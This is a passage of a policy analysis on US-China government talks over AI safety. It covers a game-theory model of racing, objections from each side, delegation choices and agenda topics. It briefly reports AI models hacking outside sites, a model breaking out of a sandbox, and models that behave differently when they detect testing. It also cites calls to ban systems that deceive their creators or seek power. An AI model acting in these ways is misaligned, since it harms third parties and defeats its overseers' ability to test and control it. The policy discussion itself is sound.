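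Chinese companies sometimes take precautions voluntarily. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Maier relied on the company's launch announcement.

Rules that covered only Chinese companies would also have limited effect. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the public would probably have an American model of similar ability by spring.

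Rules that only one country adopts leave part of the risk in place, and the more burdensome they are, the more that country loses by complying. A country can require a few weeks of security testing on its own, but it would find a halt to frontier development much harder to bear alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances, and for that reason builds its plan around a coalition led by the United States and China.

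With the third premise corrected, the more modest conclusion is that both countries need to act, but many measures don't require a signed agreement. Under what Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information about threats and how to test for them.

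Regulators matter even to this version, because a testing method that diplomats bring home binds no Chinese laboratory until a regulator requires it.

### What talks can change: a two-player example

Whether talks affect behaviour depends on what each government expects to gain by pushing ahead while the other holds back. Suppose each country can either race or be careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying models that fail. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the country that gets it.

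| What the countries do | Case A: racing carries no extra danger for the racer | Case B: an accident also hurts the racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other is careful | Racer 4, careful country 0 | Racer 3, careful country 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In case A, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China is careful, the United States gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they were both careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

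Talk alone does not change the result in case A, because a government that is certain the other will be cautious still does better by racing. A reliable penalty of more than 1 point for racing would change the result, because each government would then do better by being cautious, whatever the other did.

In case B the best choice depends on what the other country does. Caution beats racing by 4 to 3 if the other side is careful, and racing beats caution by 1 to 0 if it is not. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is careful. Then:

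- being careful gives an average of 4*p*;
- racing gives an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.

Caution is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is greater than one half. A government that thinks there is a 40% chance that the other side will be cautious should race, and one that thinks the chance is 60% should be cautious. Talks that raise its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision without any treaty or penalty.

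The threshold rises if falling behind is very harmful. If the payoff for a careful country that faces a racer is −2 instead of 0, caution is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. A government that sees second place in AI as a disaster will therefore need a lot of reassurance that the other country will be careful too.

A government's promise to be careful is weak evidence that it will be. Even a government that plans to race wants the other to be careful, since its own payoff is then 3 instead of 1, so it has a reason to promise caution whatever it plans to do. Evidence that is hard to fake should count for more, such as a delayed release or a test that the other side can repeat.

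#### Which case fits the evidence

Case B fits severe accidents and loss of control better, because OpenAI and Anthropic evidently expect accidents to hurt them. After their models hacked outside sites in July, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

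The Center for American Progress says China's leaders have a comparable motive, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. This is an American inference about Beijing's thinking, but it is consistent with Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control.

For markets and military power, case A is often closer to the truth. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation in Geneva, warned in Senate testimony that the Chinese Communist Party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast national resources to catch up with the United States and surpass it (Chhabra, 2025).

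Specialists disagree about what China wants from AI. According to a Brookings analysis, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence. If so, China would gain less than Chhabra fears from racing alone towards the most powerful systems, and case B would describe its position better.

Bessent's remark about pausing fits case B with a low *p*. His reason for not pausing was how he expected China to behave, and that reason would disappear if his expectation changed. The Center for American Progress treats this as the optimistic reading and also allows for a pessimistic one, in which Washington would continue whatever China did.

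The example also leaves out competition within each country. Anthropic and OpenAI would still be rivals even if China became perfectly careful, and the US government would have to restrain both companies if it wanted to slow down in response.

### American objections

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told reporters after the Beijing summit that an AI channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft, according to Semafor. The concern is reasonable, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning to build it.

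Sheehan acknowledges that danger and suggests that negotiators weigh each technique separately. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. If the details are too sensitive, officials could discuss general approaches to testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes withholding specialist biological knowledge and the methods testers use to make models reveal sensitive data. Singer also proposes that American developers help the government decide what is safe to disclose.

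Even with such limits, Chinese officials would learn something. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) pointed out that the United States has its own interest in the safety of Chinese systems. It cannot improve what Chinese laboratories do without telling them something, so it has to decide how much to disclose.

Beijing may also use safety talks to seek relief from export controls. Its delegates raised the subject in Geneva, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September, Roytburg reported. Singer would refuse to trade chips for safety promises. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only looser controls, partly because a government that adopts safety measures as a reluctant concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

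Chinese delegates can ask for looser US export controls on chips, but only Washington can grant them. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the controls tightened, still sees room for cooperation on AI safety. His position shows that an American can favor tighter chip controls and still support the talks.

Other Americans fear that an agreement would slow the leading country and help the follower catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of this in September while announcing a precautionary slowdown at the company. Anthropic supports engaging China on safety in its essay on AI leadership in 2028, but thinks this is most likely to succeed if the United States first closes the gaps in its restrictions on China's computing power and keeps a firm lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially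 from such restrictions.

The dialogue planned so far contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so the fear applies to a later agreement. Waiting for a secure lead is also risky. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Raschka's estimate of three months uses a different index, but it also gives little reason to expect a comfortable lead soon.

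Blumenthal also doubts that China is a trustworthy partner, but it doesn't have to be one for the two countries to exchange information. Sheehan concedes that American officials could not simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claimed to test for a given risk, but argues that a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it. That argument doesn't work for promises to limit development, because a well-informed official can still represent a government that breaks its word. The United States should not give up anything valuable for such a promise until it can check compliance.

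Finally, talks may improve China's reputation. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of human control of AI in nearly the same words speakers had used at the Security Council a day earlier. Roytburg observed that this lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump rejects new guardrails. American officials who object to China's censorship and surveillance have reason to dislike that.

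China could still present itself as responsible on AI if the United States stayed away from talks. In July, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and it can speak about responsible AI there. A closed meeting of regulators also offers much less publicity than the state visit Washington had already given Xi.

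### Chinese objections

The most common suspicion in China is that safety is a pretext for containment. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused Anthropic of advising the US government on how to hold back China's AI industry. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy institute, told People's Daily that some Americans frequently use the "China threat" as a tactic. An analysis at Fudan University noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown around the time of its stock market listing, which led observers to question its motives.

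American proposals give the suspicion some support. McGuire wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development while placing "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Washington's June order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 targeted foreign nationals.

Other American actions are hard to explain as containment alone, because they restrict American laboratories rather than Chinese ones. The government persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at home, and it exempted Chinese open-weight models from the secret framework it uses for American laboratories, according to the Center for American Progress.

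American negotiators will still have to deal with Chinese officials' suspicion that AI safety is another name for holding their country back, and this may be a bigger obstacle than any Chinese indifference to risk. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. The columnist concluded that the task now is to persuade Chinese officials that their suspicion is wrong.

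Chinese scholars and media also object to rules written in Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, insisted that all parties together draw the line between real security threats and technological competition. It also wanted the United States to first prove that the same rules apply to American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

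Xiao, a Chinese scholar, complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Chinese regulators who want jointly written rules will have to bring their own drafts.

Washington can meet part of the demand for equal treatment by pointing, for example, to Illinois, which will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. It cannot use the federal framework as proof because that framework is still secret.

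A harder objection to answer is the fear that negotiated limits would hold back a country that is still catching up. Cai warned against using AI security as a general justification for restricting open-source models, civilian AI or scientific exchange. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, said safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour talks, expect Beijing to see any pressure on its open models as a hidden attempt to make it less competitive, and they advise Washington not to apply any.

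Whether a limit would preserve the American lead depends on what it restricts. If the two countries agreed to hold back any model that could reliably complete an attack like the 32-step simulation without help, American companies would reach that limit first and have to stop first. A freeze on all new frontier training would instead keep American models ahead. China would have good reason to refuse such a freeze, and it could do so without leaving the talks.

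### Supporters who expect little

Many supporters of the talks have low expectations. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Xiao thinks it is unrealistic to expect the dialogue to end strategic rivalry.

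In the Senate, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supports the administration's approach, while Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, is open to talks but wants details. Beijing is publicly more enthusiastic about dialogue. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported this position three days after Xi's state visit ended.

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave even shared norms out of the talks for now. Two American think tanks want the talks to cover more. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of frontier AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants them to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

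This disagreement need not affect the regulators' first few meetings much. Officials who hope to negotiate limits later will first need to know what the other side tests for and how, and the more cautious supporters want regulators to discuss the same things. Sheehan accepts that parallel work may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous. The two governments would then have to adapt quickly, and they could do so faster if their regulators already understood each other's methods.

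## Choosing which agencies and experts take part

Regulators can learn each other's methods only if their governments send them to the talks or consult them beforehand. Either government could put diplomats, trade and finance officials, technical regulators, or security and military officials in charge. Foreign-policy officials ran the Geneva session in 2024, and economic officials have led since. Anyone choosing the next delegation therefore has a practical reason to ask why the Geneva session produced no results.

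### Competing explanations for Geneva

The Asia Society's 2026 analysis attributes the difficulty of holding serious talks on frontier models to how government bureaucracies are organised. It argues that such talks require technical evaluation, national-security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomatic coordination and political authorisation. In both China and the United States, different institutions handle these tasks, and the people who know most about testing models often have the least power, a problem the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

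The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of US president primarily because generalists from diplomatic and National Security Council offices staffed it. In its view, neither government had closed the gap between expertise and authority, and neither has since. Until they do, it expects an endorsement by the two leaders to produce "a channel, not a process". It accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain the more fundamental obstacles.

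MacCarthy and Schonander describe the delegations differently, saying that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Singer agrees with them. Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an expert. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American side, specialised in technology policy, but neither ran a body that tests models. "Generalist" describes the Chinese lead better, since his department handled relations with a region.

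Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the session "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Jake Sullivan attributes the lapse that followed to the incoming Trump team's lack of interest.

Staffing and preparation can explain why the meeting achieved little, but they explain the two-year silence less well. A technical agency would have been no safer from a change of president, given how quickly the White House removed the head of CAISI in April. Economic officials with no special knowledge of AI have kept the trade consultations going for eight rounds. Talks seem to last when both governments have business they need to finish, while expertise matters more to whether the meetings accomplish anything.

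### Four possible leads

Diplomats can negotiate wording and arrange the next meeting, but they have almost no authority over AI models. They can disclose their government's policy and intentions, but test results have to come from someone else. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, especially a Tsinghua University institute led by Xue Lan. On the American side, the Asia Society thinks the State Department's arms control bureau is the natural place to handle escalation and deterrence, but doubts that an arms-control approach would work for the testing and release of commercial products. Diplomats may also turn to the political disputes they already know, as they did in Geneva.

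The two governments could also use a more senior diplomatic channel. Before the May summit, a working group at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) recommended reviving something like the private line between Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. That would suit a crisis in which one government mistook an AI system's behaviour for an attack. But the group also wanted the channel to deal with Iran and Ukraine, so officials would have to divide their attention between AI and those wars.

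Trade and finance officials have more to bargain with. China's commerce ministry administers export controls, and the US Commerce Department can restrict a model's sale abroad. The US Treasury has no comparable power over models, but it can discuss banks' exposure to AI-assisted attacks and pass on whatever other agencies clear for release. If these officials lead, they may trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or semiconductors.

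Technical regulators know what to ask. CAISI could discuss in detail how to design a test, but companies give it access to their models voluntarily and would probably expect a say in what it revealed about them. It also cannot promise that an American company will do anything, and the Asia Society considers it an awkward diplomatic counterpart because it assesses Chinese models. The CAC, China's internet regulator, could explain its filing system and has real power over public services, but a meeting it led might drift towards the control of online content, where most of its experience lies.

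Security agencies know the threats best but can disclose the least. Even the NSA's benchmark for "covered" models is classified. The Asia Society does not consider the NSA a logical participant until the scope of the talks is clearer. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has sought to lead on frontier models at home, but its work centres on defending networks.

Military channels can also close during a crisis. Direct talks between the two militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. They resumed only after the Woodside summit, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

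No single group has both the knowledge and the authority, so most specialists recommend a mixture. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, proposed pairing senior officials with technical experts. The Asia Society expects an arrangement to emerge over one to two years in which expert bodies compare evaluations and security and diplomatic institutions supervise them.

### Bessent and He Lifeng in charge

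China's commerce ministry described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leads for the September session. Both have political weight. Trump gave Bessent authority over the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, and the Treasury is closer to the president than the cyber office. He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States, and his allies retain influence in the state planning commission.

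That standing lets them handle subjects far from their own departments. AsiaOne reported that Bessent announced the November understanding on military AI, which the head of a standards agency could hardly have done. But the Treasury commands no forces, so the defence ministries would have to carry out any such understanding.

The drawbacks begin with staff. The Asia Society warns that Bessent's small team will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a seat. He Lifeng has a different problem, because AI regulation lies largely outside his portfolio:

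- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC.
- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and technology policy.
- Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry, including the ministry that sets technical standards for it.

If Bessent asked how Chinese laboratories test for loss of control, He Lifeng would have to get the answer from agencies that report to Cai and Ding, who both outrank him.

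Officials also have limited time for AI because the same talks cover trade. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that when the New York talks opened, the tariff truce, then due to expire on 10 November, was at the top of the agenda, and Washington was pressing Beijing over rare-earth magnets. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. Bessent will also need people from other agencies to conduct the exchanges on testing that he promised in November.

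Replacing the two leads would mean losing their access to Trump and Xi to gain expertise that deputies could supply. It would be better for each lead to name a technical deputy, one from CAISI or its parent institute and the other from the CAC or its standards committee. The deputies should meet separately from the leads so that their work can continue during a dispute over tariffs.

### What approval from the top allows

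Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Chinese agencies need Xi's approval to take part because of how the government is structured. According to the Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 party congress, instead of creating a single chain of command. Their agencies overlap and check one another. The foreign and commerce ministries can attend talks, but they cannot make the security services, the planners or the CAC cooperate. When Xi approves the talks, all of them know that taking part is safe and expected.

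The September announcement does not specify how much Chinese officials may say. Its wording is broad enough for them to explain published rules and describe their general approach to testing. They would probably need new approval to hand over test results or discuss limits on development, since the announcement mentions neither.

Chan's suggestion of "selective sharing" fits these constraints. The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. American officials could help by sending specific questions weeks in advance, so that Chinese officials have time to get their answers approved. Hass asks for similar preparation to avoid repeating the confusion in Geneva.

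A more senior envoy would have more direct access to Xi. Before the September talks, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the party. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that his presence would make a technical exchange political. But Cai could have spoken for the system that regulates Chinese AI services, which He Lifeng cannot easily do.

### Matching counterparts by function

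Working officials need someone across the table who does a similar job. The table pairs the bodies that come closest.

| Function | United States | China | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA | Partial: a government agency faces a network of institutes |
| Classified testing | NSA for cyber; the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | No publicly known equivalent | None visible |
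| Standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Good: both issue guidance that does not by itself bind companies |
| Incident response | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | National computer emergency response team | Good for cyberattacks; unclear for a model that escapes its operator's control |
| Licensing | No licensing body; the Commerce Department can impose export controls | CAC filing and registration | None |

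Standards officials could start talks soonest. Talks on testing would be harder to start because Beijing has not said which member of CnAISDA would speak for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions, and was unsure how much influence it would have within China. Even if American testers had a productive meeting with its members, those members might be unable to change what Chinese companies do.

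Among the members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory looks like the strongest candidate. Its framework, written with the research group Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Singer notes that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the laboratory's results similar to his own company's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a more awkward choice because in 2025 Washington put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations.

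The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of institutes with real authority. It will also watch whether China includes Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has served on a UN advisory body on AI. Washington also needs to engage seriously with China's AI safety researchers. When the Asia Society wrote, American officials, including those from CAISI, had not done so, even at international meetings that both groups attended.

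The CAC officials who approve AI models have no American counterpart, and better staffing won't change that. The Commerce Department's export-control office can restrict a model, as it did to Anthropic in June, but it does not routinely clear models for release. American negotiators should explain this at the start, or the Chinese side may mistake the absence of a counterpart for evasion.

### What role the developers should have

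Small teams inside AI companies have much of the knowledge the talks need. But China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue "intergovernmental". R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks with Tsinghua, points out that this usually means companies are not invited. He thinks this format is a poor fit for AI because private firms developed the technology and no state has a monopoly on it.

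The Asia Society wants any agreement to give the laboratories a way to contribute, along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. There is an American precedent, in which Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security arm jointly developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method with other developers through the forum.

Company experts also have a large stake in what the governments decide. American developers compete with Chinese ones, and some have asked for tighter restrictions on them. The Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. An American engineer might sit across from employees of a Chinese company, and the engineer's employer would benefit if that company were sanctioned. Chinese developers also have a commercial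 interest in keeping their models open to download.

Access to models is a related dispute. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without using it. Many in Washington hear this as a demand for American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. By July, the company's programme for helping organisations defend themselves with the model had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons, but the refusal makes it a poor choice to explain American policy on access.

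Companies can also misjudge the politics. In September, American developers called for a global agreement to slow frontier AI development, and NPR reported that the idea was poorly received in China.

The safest arrangement would keep company staff as advisers. They could brief their own government before a session and answer technical questions during it, while officials decided what to offer. Consulting several competing firms would make it easier to notice when one was presenting its commercial interest as a safety requirement, and CAISI could check technical claims that mattered to the outcome.

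### What has come out of Track 2

Unofficial talks have given officials ideas, though fewer than the organisers hoped. Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of such talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Participants claim one major success. In Brookings (2025), an event transcript, the institution said the two teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions, the principle Biden and Xi endorsed in Peru. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined talks on military AI, told NPR that years of quiet Track 2 discussion had made this possible.

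Both have a stake in the value of such talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already considered the restraint wise for its own reasons, so that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The informal talks may well have shown officials that the principle was safe to propose, but there is little sign that the talks changed either country's nuclear policy.

A better-documented case comes from Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She told NPR that while military talks were suspended, her side deliberately used informal Track 2 meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed contact, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. The official talks later resumed.

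The Brookings-Tsinghua work on vocabulary has had less effect. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six military terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they set their definitions side by side and did not try to agree on shared ones. The American list appeared that August and had gained ten more terms by January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). When the two governments announced their dialogue eight months later, they used different names for it and did not define an AI incident.

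The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more ambitious and include scientists from other countries. They met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among the signatories of the first statement. Yao also supports CnAISDA, so the group's ideas may reach Chinese institutions through him.

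These scientists asked for much more than governments have accepted. The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also proposes that developers prove to their own national authorities that their models will not cross such lines, and it calls for incident reporting.

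The governments have since agreed to an incident channel, and TC260's latest framework warns of several of the same behaviours. The scientists may not have persuaded anyone, because incidents in 2026 gave officials their own reasons to act. Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted the ban or required developers to supply the proof.

Other groups cover the economic side. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025. Participants, including people from industry, discussed proposals for more communication between the two governments. Official AI talks followed within a year, but alarm over Mythos is a better explanation for their timing than this dialogue.

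Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who joined several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing last summer, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Edelman values the deniability, which lets a government drop an idea that fails, but it also means that no official has to act on a good idea. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said such talks can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Each government could at least assign an official to collect proposals from these talks before every session and tell the organisers which ones it intends to raise.

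## Setting the agenda and keeping it apart from the dispute over chips

Neither government has published an agenda for the AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest public list of subjects in a speech in New York on 10 November, and Beijing has offered no comparable list. He expected the two sides to set up the incident channel and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported that he also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

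Xiao, of Tsinghua University, considers this a mistake by China because it lets the United States shape the agenda, even though Beijing keeps asking for technical engagement instead of politicised discussion. She also criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adding new restrictions.

Chinese scholars have supplied some of what Beijing left out. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions, summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*:

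- **Reciprocity.** Each side shares the same kinds of information, such as incident reports, evaluation methods and the results of deliberate attempts to make models misbehave.
- **Bounded scope.** The talks keep to high-risk matters, including cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and the protection of critical infrastructure.
- **Openness.** Developing countries get a say, so that AI governance does not become a closed club of technological powers.

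Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would add AI's effects on employment and its uses in public health and climate policy. None of these three scholars proposes including export controls in the dialogue. An American negotiator who wants to keep chips off the agenda could therefore cite Chinese proposals.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The two governments' stated positions are closest on misuse by non-state actors. In May, Bessent wanted "best practices" to keep such groups from getting powerful models, Semafor reported. In July, the chair's statement at China's main AI conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Xi asked Trump in September for joint efforts to prevent misuse, according to China Daily.

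Events this autumn made the subject more urgent. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them.

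The British agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much of the remedy is therefore domestic. The two governments could still help each other by sharing the signs that identify a criminal group or by acting against those who resell access to AI models.

Such exchanges would reveal little if officials discuss criminals rather than their own defences. Both governments run cyber operations, so neither will tell the other which of its power stations has weak software. Xiao proposes agreeing on protected categories of infrastructure and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The governments could agree to protect hospitals as a category without giving attackers a useful list of particular hospital networks.

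Biological weapons are a harder subject. Xiao calls biological misuse and cyberattacks a logical place to start, but Washington's June order set its threshold for "covered" models by cyber ability alone. The questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen are also dangerous to share. Officials could begin with how synthetic DNA companies screen their orders, which they can discuss without sharing information about any model. Neither Bessent's November list nor Xiao's includes chemical weapons, though screening chemical orders would raise similar questions.

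### Loss of control

American officials raised the risk of losing control of AI in Geneva in 2024, and the Chinese delegates dismissed it. The two governments' public positions have since nearly reversed. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted Trump's post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

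An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned before the May summit that loss of control of AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. On the American side, Bessent's phrase about human judgement comes closest to addressing loss of control, but he may have meant only military decisions.

The change in tone proves less than it seems, since Xi's words do not oblige any Chinese laboratory to run a test. But the two countries' interests overlap, because a company that loses control of a model is likely to suffer first, along with its country.

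Sheehan told a Brookings audience in October that the two sides could exchange techniques without accepting binding limits. He suggested they work on how to evaluate models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build sandboxes (closed testing environments) that a model cannot escape. Better sandboxes do not make a model more capable, so a laboratory gives up little by describing how it builds them.

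Test results are more sensitive. A company that reported how its newest internal model broke out of a sandbox would also disclose what that model can do, perhaps months before release. Officials could compare testing methods first and discuss unreleased models later.

At the same event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework. He replied, "The short answer is no." He thinks the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so he would begin with standards and principles.

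### Safeguards on open-weight models

The governments are furthest apart on open-weight models. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. US officials have also considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, including open-weight ones, according to Xiao.

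Chinese officials present openness as a public good, while Americans disagree among themselves about it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The two countries' interests are closer than these positions suggest. A criminal who downloads a Chinese model can use it to attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, and American companies publish capable open-weight models too.

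Talks on this subject would also require the two governments to share few secrets, because either can download a published model and test it without permission. If American officials begin by asking Chinese companies to stop publishing models, they will probably make no progress. They could instead ask what developers measure and remove before publication. Moonshot, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it. Chinese officials could ask Amazon the same question about its Ergo model, which would partly meet Cai's demand for reciprocity.

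### Checks before release

Bessent has put pre-release testing on his list, and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, used the image of checking the brakes before setting off. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare testing expectations, ways of classifying risks and responsible release practices.

China's filing system and the American framework check models for different things, but each side could still learn what the other does when a model fails and who decides whether it can be released anyway.

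The secrecy around Washington's own framework makes reciprocity awkward for it. American officials can hardly ask which findings lead the CAC to hold back a chatbot if they will not say which scores lead the NSA to call a model "covered". The White House could solve part of the problem by releasing a short description of the framework without the classified thresholds.

### Wider access to AI's benefits

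The September agreement covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) noted, but the two governments probably mean different things by "benefits".

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, broadly beneficial and for the good", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). A Chinese delegate can easily use that language to argue that American chip controls deny those benefits to others. In its notice of the November chip rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while protecting national security.

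Discussing this subject requires almost no secret information, but it is also the subject that could most easily draw the talks into the dispute over chips. Officials can limit that risk by choosing particular projects, such as protecting children or using AI in public health. These projects would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they would give Beijing a chance to make its own proposals.

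### The chip rules after 16 November

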